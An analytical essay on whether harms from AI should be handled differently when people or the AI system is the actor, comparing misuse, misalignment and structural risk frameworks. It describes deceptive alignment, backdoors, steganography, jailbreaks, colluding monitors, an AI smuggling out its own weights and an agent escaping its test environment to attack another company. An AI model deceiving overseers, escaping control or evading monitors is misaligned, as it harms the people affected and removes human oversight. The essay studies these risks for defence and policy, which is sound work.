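# Does it matter whether people or an AI system caused the harm?

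## The question and the terms it needs

When an attack or a disaster involves artificial intelligence (AI), people may have planned the harm and used an AI system to carry it out, or the system may have pursued a goal that nobody gave it. The two can also mix and be hard to separate. Specialists in AI safety, security and law disagree about how much this difference should change how others respond to the harm. The disagreement matters in practice because a government under attack may have to act before it knows whether people or an AI system are behind it.

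Suppose an AI system directs a group of armed drones that kill thirty people in a market square. In one version, a commander in an armed faction ordered the attack, naming the square and the hour, and the system carried out the order. In another, the commander had set the system to guard a road several streets away, but it attacked the market because doing so served a goal that it had picked up in training and that nobody had noticed. The weapons and the deaths are the same in both versions. What should differ in the response?

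### Four things a response can be for

Whether it matters depends on what the response is for. The most urgent job is to stop the harm under way. Responders have to jam the drones' radio links, shoot the drones down or clear the streets. Much of that work is similar whether people or an AI system chose the target, although responders can at least try to contact a human faction.

Preventing a repeat is a different job, done by different people. If the faction ordered the attack, investigators would ask who had access to the command system and how to keep them out of it. If the system chose the target itself, investigators would urgently want to know where else the same software is running, since a goal that one copy learned in training is presumably present in all of them.

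Deterrence, which is closely related to retaliation, means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose by it. A faction can fear an air strike or the loss of its bank accounts, but it is much less clear whether an AI system can expect to lose anything in the sense needed for a threat to work.

Assigning blame and costs takes longer and falls to courts, insurers and legislators. The commander, the manufacturer and the ministry that bought the drones could all bear responsibility, and the families of the dead will want compensation whether people or an AI system caused the deaths.

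Planners already separate some of these jobs. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise at the research organisation RAND, in which players advised a US president during a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. The players had to consider whether to shut down digital systems to contain the attack, how to prevent further attacks, and which military options might deter or defeat a hostile state. Whether the actor matters can depend on the job, so two people can argue about it at length when one is thinking about radio jamming and the other about a trial.

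### Actors, agents and mechanisms

An actor is whoever or whatever pursues the harmful outcome, whether a person, a group, a state or an AI system. Calling an AI system an actor means that its pursuit of a goal explains the harm and that no person's order does. It doesn't imply that the system is conscious or guilty. This usage has reached policy debate. The Washington Times (2025) reported a RAND expert's warning that policymakers should plan for AI tools autonomous enough to count as independent actors in world affairs.

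An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts guided, gives examples of what agents do, such as creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has almost the same definition, and adds that an agent makes plans and adapts when the outcomes along the way are uncertain. Philosophers use "agent" for anyone who acts, which causes confusion here. An AI agent directs the drones in both versions of the market attack, but it is the actor only in the version where no one ordered the attack.

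The mechanism is the causal path that leads to the harm. A stolen password or a hijacked weapon can be part of a mechanism. In the market square, the mechanism includes software that can select a target, a release of weapons that no human has to confirm, and a recall signal that arrives late or not at all. None of these is a motive, so one can describe a mechanism fully without knowing who the actor was.

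Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues treat misalignment as a propensity, a standing tendency of the system, so a misaligned system that never gets the chance to hurt anybody may never do so. They also allow the relevant intentions to be those of developers, users, a community or society as a whole. This broader usage makes it harder to separate misuse from misalignment. If a commander orders a drone system to kill people in a market and it obeys, the system is aligned with his intentions but misaligned with those of the people in the market. Defining misalignment by the intentions of developers and users keeps his crime under misuse, where most people would put it.

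A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the authority of any person or organisation. The term is broader than what Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. If an AI agent escapes its test environment and engineers switch it off an hour later, it was rogue for that hour, but the incident was not a loss of control scenario. A misaligned system is not necessarily rogue, since it can operate inside a company under close supervision and follow instructions most of the time.

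Attribution means finding out who or what carried out an act, and on whose behalf. With AI agents it has at least two parts, which are tracing the agents' origin or owner and telling an accident from an intended attack. Smith and colleagues recorded that players in the RAND exercise asked for ways to do both. Doing the first can leave the second unresolved. For example, a serial number on a wrecked drone may identify its owner within the day without showing whether the commander gave the order.

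A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, how, and what would stop it. The term comes from computer security. A glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models both the attacking and the defending side of something such as an application, a host or a piece of data. This definition does not require naming the attacker. Much of the dispute is about whether a threat model for AI should name one.

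### How the categories came about

Researchers drew up most of these categories before there were many capable AI agents to apply them to. Accidents were the first to become a research subject of their own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined them as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of AI systems. The paper supported work on security, privacy, fairness and policy but did not cover those subjects. It sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but lack the resources to check the system against it often enough. The objective may also be right, but the training data or the model too poor for the system to learn the right behaviour.

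The running example in *Concrete Problems* is a fictional robot that cleans offices. It knocks over a vase because that route is faster. If its reward depends on an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none. While trying out new techniques, it might push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. None of these cases involves an adversary, and the remedy in each is better engineering. Its six authors deliberately avoided extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought unnecessary and likely to produce imprecise speculation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the problems with real deployments to look for difficulties that the original scheme did not address.

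By 2019 many people in the field divided AI risks into misuse and accident. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) started from this division in their essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They understood misuse broadly, as unethical use, with malicious use as the clearest case. Their examples include faked video for political disruption and drones used as mobile bombs. Accidents were harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings.

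They objected that both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers then concentrate on the same step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culpable individuals. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means studying how a technology changes people's incentives and the surroundings in which they make decisions, and how those incentives in turn shape the technology.

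They offered a counterfactual test. If changing one person's behaviour (a malicious user's, say, or a careless engineer's) would have cut the risk substantially, the misuse and accident perspectives are adequate. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. One of their examples concerns nuclear weapons. If AI makes it much easier to track missiles and submarines that a state had thought safe from attack, that state has a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if its motives are purely defensive. A war could follow in which nobody misused an AI system, no AI system failed, and no AI system did any of the fighting.

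Later schemes mostly kept this three-way shape but sorted by a different question. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms to whole societies by accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The six endpoints of its decision tree range from harm for which no single group is accountable to weapons held by states. Its example of harm without an accountable party is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Every question in the tree concerns the people who created or deployed the technology, and none treats an AI system as an actor.

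The distinction matters in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility. People who use AI as a tool are primarily responsible for misuse, and AI systems themselves for misalignment, while systemic risks arise from complex interactions that no single actor intended. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and Google DeepMind's researchers use four areas. The middle category, misalignment or malfunction, changed between 2016 and 2025. The cleaning robot of 2016 was a badly designed instrument, whereas a misaligned system, on the newer account, pursues goals of its own, which makes it possible to ask whether one should respond to it as one would to a person.

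The wider literature had not yet addressed that question by 2024. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks gathered from earlier publications, codes each entry by the entity that causes the risk (human or AI) and by intent. Of its entries on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, 75% describe people acting on purpose. So for events like the market attack, most authors had assumed a human culprit. There is less agreement in the entries on risks from interacting AI systems, where no combination of entity and intent accounts for more than 32% of those entries.

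### One event, several categories

A real event can fall into more than one category, as an example from Zwetsloot and Dafoe shows. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Commentators first blamed brittle computer vision, which would make the death an accident in the 2016 sense. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, and so might a company in which nobody gained by disabling a brake. Anyone who classifies the crash under only one heading will miss one of these remedies.

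A second example is hypothetical and involves both misuse and misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that define the model. This is misuse because the person deliberately commits a crime with an AI system's help, and it is misalignment because the system pursues a goal its developers never intended. Since each needs the other, there may be no useful answer to the question of which one is the real actor.

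The drone case becomes just as awkward if the commander tells the system to hold the district no matter what and leaves the method to it. He has then neither ordered a massacre nor ruled one out.

### Three positions

The dispute over what to do with such cases has three main positions.

One view is that how the harm happens matters most. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024) proposes treating any group of humans and AI systems that grabs power illegitimately as one kind of problem, usually without needing to know who is in charge of the group.

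On one view, whether people or an AI system caused the harm matters most. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because measures against malicious people differ considerably from measures against a hostile AI system.

The remaining position focuses on the responsible person or organisation, whatever the machine did. Krueger (2023) raises a similar concern in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objecting that the word "accident" excuses developers who should have known better.

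## The case that the mechanism matters more than the actor

The argument for putting the mechanism first starts from a change in how people use AI. Someone who misuses an ordinary chatbot types each question and acts on each answer, but someone who misuses an AI agent can state a goal and leave. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to shut down a hospital's network, while another agent adopts the same goal without being asked. Both agents then look for a weak password, copy themselves to a second machine and disable the backups. In his 2024 talk, Ngo argued that as AI systems turn from tools into agents, misuse and misalignment will look identical in many ways except for the very first step. He doubted that this step was the right place to divide threat models.

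Ngo drew on research he had done at OpenAI, and he meant the talk as a provocation. He observed that the other speakers at the event disagreed about whether AI risk comes in three types or four, but that they all separated misuse from misalignment. (*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, another talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four: misuse, systemic risks, accidents and misalignment.) Ngo suggested dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment, which he thought was of little use for technical work or governance.

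### How far the defences coincide

He claims that a team trying hard to prevent misuse will end up doing much of the technical work that prevents misalignment. His simplest example is monitoring. A company needs much the same apparatus to check its models' actions for misalignment as it does to check users' requests for misuse.

Ngo also compared two kinds of model that change their behaviour. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want for a time and then switches to a different policy, while a backdoored model switches when its input contains a hidden trigger that someone planted. In both cases some set of inputs produces a radical change, and engineers want to find those inputs before the model receives them in use. Ngo also compared steganography, in which AI systems hide messages to each other in innocent-looking text, with jailbreaking, in which a user words a request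 so that the model drops its safeguards. In both, a model receives an input that leads it to do something bad.

These are analogies, and Ngo offered no measurements of how much work they would save. Monitoring is the most convincing because one set of records can serve both purposes. The comparison with backdoors is looser. Someone who plants a backdoor has to pick a trigger they can use later, such as an odd phrase, which a search might find. A deceptive model could react to something as diffuse as signs that nobody is watching, which is much harder to list as test inputs.

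In *Who Owns This Agent?*, a paper on tracing AI agents, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe a problem that victims face whether or not anybody meant them harm. Victims can see what an agent does but can't tell which account runs it. The company hosting the underlying language model can see the account but doesn't know what the agent does in the outside world. They propose that an authorised investigator place a distinctive signal, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company can then find the account by searching a narrow window of its logs for the signal.

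If a well-meaning operator's agent has gone wrong, a reference code in a support message is enough to trace it. A malicious operator may put a filter in front of the model that rewrites whatever comes in, which would remove the code. The investigator then has to build the signal from things the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call, so that the filter can't remove it without spoiling the agent's work. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat intent as the factor that most directly shapes the tracing problem. But the procedure is the same in both cases, so an investigator who doesn't know the operator's intent could presumably use the tougher signal from the start and proceed with some extra effort.

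Their account of one real intrusion also supports Ngo's view. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which detected and contained the attack before anyone had traced it to OpenAI.

The overlap is weakest in alignment training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many methods for making AI systems do what people want also make the systems more useful to people with bad intentions. Misaligned systems are less useful to them because a person can't carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't reliably follow their goals. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual work, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a milder version of the problem may exist today.

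One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Developers generally use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways round it, and a tiny amount of cheap further training can undo it. That leaves a helpful model, which they consider more dangerous in the wrong hands than one never trained to be helpful.

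Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the conflict is inevitable. Developers might build a system whose goals have a fixed end point, or align it with the interests of everyone it could affect, not only its owner's. Either might lower the risk of a takeover without raising the risk of misuse. Ngo's technical examples mostly concern watching AI systems and finding their weak points, and the objection largely doesn't apply to that work. But it does show that not all work on misalignment also protects against misuse.

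### Misaligned coalitions

For governance, Ngo's proposal is to oppose groups of humans and AI systems that grab power illegitimately, usually without first finding out who leads them. He calls such groups *misaligned coalitions*, and his examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. In some of them, he said, nobody might know who is in charge. (*AI-enabled coups* reports a similar overlap between coups and AI takeover.)

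The idea is most useful when leadership has shifted gradually. Suppose the armed faction from the market attack relies on an AI system to plan raids, move money and choose targets. At first the commander studies each plan before approving it. Later he approves them unread, and by the end he couldn't overrule the system if he tried. Outsiders can't tell when he lost control, but they can still freeze the faction's accounts, stop its drone deliveries and cut off its computing power, all of which weakens the coalition whoever leads it.

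Under this definition, a drone system that attacks a market because of some odd goal from its training may not belong to a misaligned coalition, because it is not necessarily grabbing power. Applying the definition also requires judging which ways of gaining power are illegitimate, and the two sides in a civil war will disagree about that.

Ngo said that misuse and misalignment both differ radically depending on which actors are involved, and gave biological weapons as an example. People who worry that terrorists will build them with openly released AI models tend to want fewer such models. But he said that most of the worst biological weapons probably come from military programmes, and a state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone releases it openly. Open models might be worth having against a state because they help the defenders. The best policy on open models can therefore depend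 on which humans pose the threat, even when the weapon is the same. The threat from misaligned AI varies just as much. A system on one server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one that an AI company has deployed to a million people, or one in use throughout a major military.

The actor still matters to Ngo, but its size and position matter more than whether it is human. People who worry about small actors tend to fear the spread of AI, while those who worry about large ones tend to fear its concentration. He suspected that American Democrats would lean towards the first fear and Republicans towards the second, and he wanted a frame that would keep AI safety from splitting along party lines. A government that adopts his frame still has to learn a lot about its opponent, including its weapons, its computing power and the institutions it has infiltrated, but it can often put off asking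 whether a human is in charge.

### Cases that fit neither category

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, sorts bad outcomes by who wanted them: the people involved (misuse), the AI but not its human creators (misalignment), or nobody in power (accident). She criticizes these categories by giving a case that falls under all three.

Grace then describes Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His company would thrive with the system and struggle without it. Bob suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as businesses use petrol vehicles even when their owners expect climate change to be a catastrophe. The systems' actual goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and they eventually spend all the resources in the universe on many flourishing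 twenty-first-century companies.

This future looks like misalignment because it satisfies the AI systems' values, but it also sounds like misuse because Bob and people like him chose it knowingly. The legislators and manufacturers who left the choice to Bob may have done so by accident. Grace concludes that the outcome needed both Bob and the system, and that it may make no sense to trace it to the values of either one alone. She considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not an odd exception.

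Her case only partly supports the argument for mechanisms. It shows that the question of who caused a disaster may not have a single answer. But monitoring would not stop Bob, since his purchase is presumably legal and the system delivers what he paid for. To prevent the outcome, someone would have to change what people like Bob gain by buying. That remedy is much closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective than to the shared defences Ngo has in mind.

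Krueger is also more interested in structure, and thinks that most existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, resembles climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation prevents it. He objects that "accident" hides developers' negligence, and he finds "misuse" misleading because it suggests a villain who got exactly what he wanted, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He writes that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. Krueger later clarified that he objects more to treating the two words as a dichotomy than to either word itself.

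Some readers who replied to Krueger's post disagreed. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that people get blamed for accidents all the time. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant, had the word "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted to keep the distinction between an AGI killing everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on and an AGI doing so because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers assume that somebody must have wanted it, even after he has told them 25 times that he means the unintended case.

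Rob Bensinger, another reader, found the concepts "very natural" because when an AGI does something terrible, its developers either intended that or didn't. In mixed cases, such as when someone tries to become a dictator with the help of an AGI but fails to align it, Bensinger counts the result as an accident, because what the person wanted doesn't matter if he can't achieve it. This rule works for the failed dictator but not for Bob, who does get his thriving business, while the AI systems get control of the future.

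Krueger asked Bensinger whether intending an outcome means seeking it or only being able to predict it, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer. If intent requires seeking the outcome, Byrnes and Bensinger have a fairly clear distinction, but if foreseeing it is enough, a developer who knew the danger and went ahead falls into the same category as a murderer, and the distinction separates far less than they hoped. Byrnes claimed only that the distinction was "pretty solid", and he agreed with Krueger that accident versus misuse is a poor way to divide the existential risk from AGI. His counterexample is a war in which each country's AGI helps its side to win and everyone dies in the crossfire.

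Byrnes and Bensinger defend the distinction mainly because it makes clear which disaster someone is talking about. This is compatible with most of what Ngo says, since two disasters can begin differently and call for the same safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) challenges Ngo more directly. It argues that autonomous misalignment and harmful human use need not have the same causes or require the same safeguards, and notes that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended.

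### A precedent in safety engineering

Engineers had a similar dispute before there were capable AI agents. Safety experts traditionally try to prevent losses from the unintentional actions of well-meaning people, while security experts focus on intentional actions by hostile ones, and the two groups mostly work separately. Young and Leveson (2014), in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory*, objected that investigators may never be able to determine intent. They thought this might not matter if engineers concentrated on preventing losses regardless of intent. For example, a nuclear power plant has to produce power without releasing radioactivity, whether the danger comes from a faulty valve or a saboteur.

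Young and Leveson also had a practical reason. Defenders control the design of their own system but have very little influence over who attacks it. If they begin with a list of likely attackers, a simple attack by someone they left out may succeed. Young and Leveson would rather begin with the losses that nobody is willing to accept and work back to the system states that could produce them.

Their method for doing so is STPA-Sec, an extension of a hazard-finding technique called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the unacceptable losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw the system's control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Next they look for unsafe commands. In a missile defence system, launching an interceptor at a friendly aircraft is unsafe, but so is failing to launch one at an enemy aircraft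 or launching it too late. A command can also stop too soon or continue for too long. Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command. STPA-Sec differs from STPA only in this last step, where it includes deliberate acts among the causes.

Proponents of this view cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, as one example. The automated control system registered a speed below the true one and signaled the centrifuges to speed up when they were already at their maximum. A broken sensor could have caused the same command and damage. An independent speed limit would guard against both causes, unless the saboteurs also managed to disable it.

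This precedent is encouraging but incomplete. In 2014 engineers were using STPA in a wide variety of industries, but they had only begun to try STPA-Sec, and a formal comparison with conventional security analysis was unfinished. *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020) again argued for integrated methods. Young and Leveson still wanted engineers to consider intent, but only once they understood the system. For the drones in the market, engineers would first agree that armed drones must never be over a crowd with nobody able to recall them, and then work out whether a commander, a thief or the software might cause that.

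### Expected loss

A formula makes it possible to say when a defender can ignore the actor. For each actor $i$, take the chance of an attempt $a_i$, the chance $s_i$ that an attempt succeeds and the loss $\ell_i$ if it does. The expected loss is the sum over all actors:

$$L = \sum_i a_i \, s_i \, \ell_i$$

Terrorism researchers use similar measures. Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005) recommended in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* that the US Department of Homeland Security define terrorism risk as expected annual consequences. The literature reviewed in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* generally treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which correspond roughly to attempt, success and loss.

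In this invented example, every successful attack causes a loss of 1. People have a 0.10 chance of attempting an attack and a 0.2 chance of succeeding if they do, so they contribute 0.02 to the expected loss. An AI system has a 0.02 chance of attempting an attack but a 0.5 chance of succeeding, so it contributes 0.01, which brings the total to 0.03. Defenders could halve every success rate, perhaps with a check that all attackers have to get past, or halve the chance of a human attempt, perhaps by threatening punishment. But they may have misjudged the threat, so that the AI system really contributes 0.02 and people 0.01. The table gives the expected loss under both assumptions, with people's contribution first in each sum.

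| Measure | People contribute 0.02, AI 0.01 | People contribute 0.01, AI 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 | 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 |
| Halve every success rate | 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015 | 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015 |
| Halve human attempts | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.025 |
| End human attempts | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 | 0 + 0.02 = 0.02 |

Halving every success rate leaves 0.015 in both columns, so defenders can choose this option without knowing where most of the danger comes from. Halving the human attempts is worse in both columns, and considerably worse if the AI system is the main threat. Even ending human attempts altogether is better than halving every success rate only if people are the main threat.

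The same holds for other numbers. Let $L$ be the expected loss and $h$ people's share of it. A measure that cuts every success rate by a fraction $f$ leaves a loss of $L(1-f)$, which doesn't depend on $h$. A measure that cuts human attempts by a fraction $g$ leaves $L(1-gh)$. The second measure is better only if $gh$ is greater than $f$, so a defender has to know something about $h$ to tell whether it is.

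All this assumes that $f$ is the same for people and AI systems, which is untrue of measures that fail against one kind of actor. It also assumes that reducing one actor's contribution doesn't increase the other's, but the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe violates this. Suppose better alignment training halves the AI system's attempts but also makes it more useful to people who misuse it, raising their success rate from 0.2 to 0.25. With the original numbers, the AI system's contribution falls to 0.005, people's rises to 0.025, and the total is still 0.03. If the AI system is the main threat, as in the right-hand column, the same proportional changes reduce the total to 0.0225. Nobody can tell whether the training is worthwhile as a defence without knowing how much of the danger comes from each actor.

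Attackers also respond to defences. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, warned that formulas of this type can lead governments to spend money on the wrong protections. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains that an intelligent adversary looks for targets where vulnerability and consequences are high, so the three terms depend on each other. If one hospital halves the success rate of attacks on its network, criminals may attack another hospital, and the country's expected loss hardly changes. A capable AI agent could presumably switch targets too, so the problem applies to both kinds of actor. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that blocking one pathway to catastrophe is weak evidence about the overall risk until somebody has examined the alternative routes.

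Ngo's argument is therefore strongest for safeguards that every route to the harm must pass through, provided that they hinder people and AI systems about equally and don't make either more capable. Cutting the link through which an intruder controls a hospital's machines comes close to meeting these conditions, at least while the attack is under way. The argument also covers only stopping and preventing harm. The formula has no term for guilt, and a court deciding who should compensate the families of the people killed in the market will need to know what the commander ordered.

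## The case that the actor changes the response

There are fewer safeguards that hinder people and AI systems equally than Ngo's argument requires. A hospital can keep criminals out of its network by guarding its passwords, but the AI agent that schedules its operations already has one. Guarding the passwords therefore lowers the criminals' chance of success but not the agent's. Because the measure doesn't cut every success rate in the expected-loss formula by the same fraction, the hospital has to know something about who is likely to attack.

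### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan groups risks by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by subjects such as hacking. Shah and colleagues chose this grouping so that similar defences would reduce the dangers within each area.

In the plan, misuse means that a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets its help to attack a power grid. Misalignment means that the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, as when it gives confident answers that survive human checking but that it knows are wrong. The plan uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include a system with an instinctive bias and even one that came to believe during training that some harmful action is good.

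The other two areas have no adversary. A mistake is harm that the system didn't know it would cause. For example, an agent running a power grid may overload a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance, and black out a city. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, when no change to one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would have prevented the harm. This test is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. Shah and colleagues set both areas aside because ordinary testing already deals well with mistakes, and structural risks often need new institutions that a developer can't supply.

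They don't claim that the four areas are exclusive or complete. For a mixed case, such as the misaligned system that recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights, they recommend defences from each area involved. This is a practical reply to Ngo and Grace because a company, although it has to pay for both sets of defences, can adopt them without deciding whether the person or the AI is the real actor.

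### Defences against outsiders and insiders

The plan against misuse is to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would use them. The company first tests whether a model could cause severe harm. If it could, engineers train it to refuse harmful requests. They also watch for suspicious use, restrict the riskiest capabilities to vetted customers and protect the weights from theft. Testers then try to get past these safeguards. They may have full knowledge of them, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. Removing a dangerous capability altogether would be better, but in 2025 Shah and colleagues described that as technically elusive.

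Most of these measures assume that the danger comes from outside the company. A misaligned system is already running on the company's computers, so it can act without opening an account or stealing its own weights. Training it to refuse users' requests also does little good if it acts without being asked.

The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a system that pursues the intended goal, which gets harder as systems become more capable than the people judging them. One proposal is to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers for a human judge, so that if one copy hides a subtle error, the other should expose it. For the second line, engineers assume that the first has failed and treat the system like an employee they don't trust. They limit what it can reach, log what it does and run it in closed environments. A monitor that is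 cheap to run checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a more capable and expensive one.

Monitoring, access limits and adversarial testing appear in both halves of the plan, so Ngo is right about many of the defences. But they have to meet different requirements in each half. When one AI system monitors another, the monitor may also be misaligned and choose not to report what it finds, so Shah and colleagues want any safety argument that relies on monitoring to allow for collusion. A company that uses AI to monitor its human customers has much less reason to fear that the monitor will side with them. Adversarial testing also differs, because people test for misuse by posing as malicious customers, but test defences against misalignment by prompting or retraining the model to attempt harm and seeing how far it gets.

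One safeguard doesn't depend on the actor, because a model too weak to cause severe harm is safe whoever wants the harm. Shah and colleagues accept this argument for both misuse and misalignment, but they warned in 2025 that it might soon stop applying to misalignment.

At that time, Google DeepMind carried out the misuse half of its plan through its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy for testing models and adding protections, while its work on misalignment began with better oversight. The company has continued to plan separately for a hostile system. Its later security plan treats AI agents as potential rogue insiders in case alignment fails, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026).

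### When alignment helps the wrong person

A defence against one actor can also strengthen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make this point about training models to be helpful, but their argument extends to other methods. One is representation engineering, in which researchers identify the internal activity that goes with a trait such as honesty or power-seeking and strengthen or weaken it. The technique can make a model more honest or more deceptive.

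The danger depends on who has access. Anyone who can send a model messages can try a jailbreak, while retraining it requires at least a service that lets customers do so. Changing its internal activity requires the weights, which normally limits the technique to the developer unless someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by designers the most straightforward case, since designers have every alignment method and know how to use it. A government could also force designers to use these methods.

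The conflict is especially clear with corrigibility, a common aim in AI safety. A corrigible system lets people correct it, so its developers can fix a bad goal before it does damage. But anyone who takes control of the system can change its goal just as easily. A system that firmly resisted misuse would resist anyone who took control of it, and if its own goals were slightly wrong, it would presumably resist its developers' corrections too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suspect a similar trade-off with agency, the degree to which a system pursues goals on its own. More agency raises the risk of misalignment, but an AGI intent on resisting misuse would probably succeed. Weaker agents lack that protection, and they give attackers more openings than a chatbot does.

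Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares its owner's current goals, whereas a dynamically aligned one adjusts as those goals change. A plot with many steps usually changes, so dynamic alignment is more useful to a plotter. Static alignment limits the plotter, but it also leaves an honest owner with a misaligned system if the owner's goals change. They leave open which kind current methods produce.

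Some methods need not involve this trade-off. Apart from goals with a fixed end point and alignment with everyone's interests, they suggest building systems that follow habits suited to particular situations and don't plan ahead. They are also fairly hopeful about robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when its inputs are unusual or hostile. It makes jailbreaks harder without giving the model any new behaviour for a criminal to exploit. (The drawback is that people might be unable to redirect a perfectly robust system with bad goals.)

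Social measures look better still. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other "uniform improvements." Their candidates include slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess a model before its release, clarifying who is liable for harm and requiring companies to know who their customers are. Publishing a model's weights is more doubtful because, although it lets independent researchers study the model and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, it also gives more people the chance to misuse it.

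The trade-off is plausible, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter necessarily speculative, examine only a few techniques, and don't estimate the trade-off's size. A company can therefore infer from their argument that it should check whom each method helps, but not that it should do less alignment work.

### Weak and powerful people

Misuse covers two different threats. One is that people with little power gain the means to do enormous damage. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, and a capable AI system might help a similar group succeed. This threat matters most where attacking is easier than defending, since otherwise the same systems could help defenders keep up.

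In the other, people who are already powerful gain more control over everyone else. A president might use AI to overthrow the constitution and then keep every citizen under surveillance, or the head of an AI company might use its most advanced model to take over a country.

Refusal training and customer checks are reasonable defences against the cult, but they are much weaker against the head of the company, who is authorised to use the model and can order engineers to remove the refusals. Read strictly, DeepMind's definitions leave this person out. Misuse requires the user to act against the developer's intent, and misalignment requires the system to do so, but here both act as the developer intends. Limiting how many people can access the weights on their own authority, one of the plan's security measures, would still help.

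Refusal training has some use here too. If the ordinary model won't help with a coup, the plotter needs a version without that training, and colleagues can guard that version or notice that someone has asked for it. But much of what a would-be dictator needs looks like routine work, such as sorting police records, and a model has little reason to refuse it. A government may also have the legal authority to take over the model. The remedies are then mostly political, starting with making sure enough people know which models exist and who is using them.

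Ngo would agree with much of this, because he thinks an actor's size and position matter a great deal. The cult and the company head are both human, but they call for different defences.

### What deterrence requires

Most safeguards work by making an attack fail, but a threat has to change the actor's mind. The actor must have something to lose and must believe that it will be punished if, and only if, it attacks. It must also still exist, as the same actor, when the punishment comes.

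A simple inequality combines most of this. Let $R$ be what the actor expects if it refrains, $W$ what it gets from an attack that goes unpunished, $P$ what it gets if punishment follows, and $q$ the chance of punishment. The threat deters a calculating actor if

$$R > (1-q)W + qP.$$

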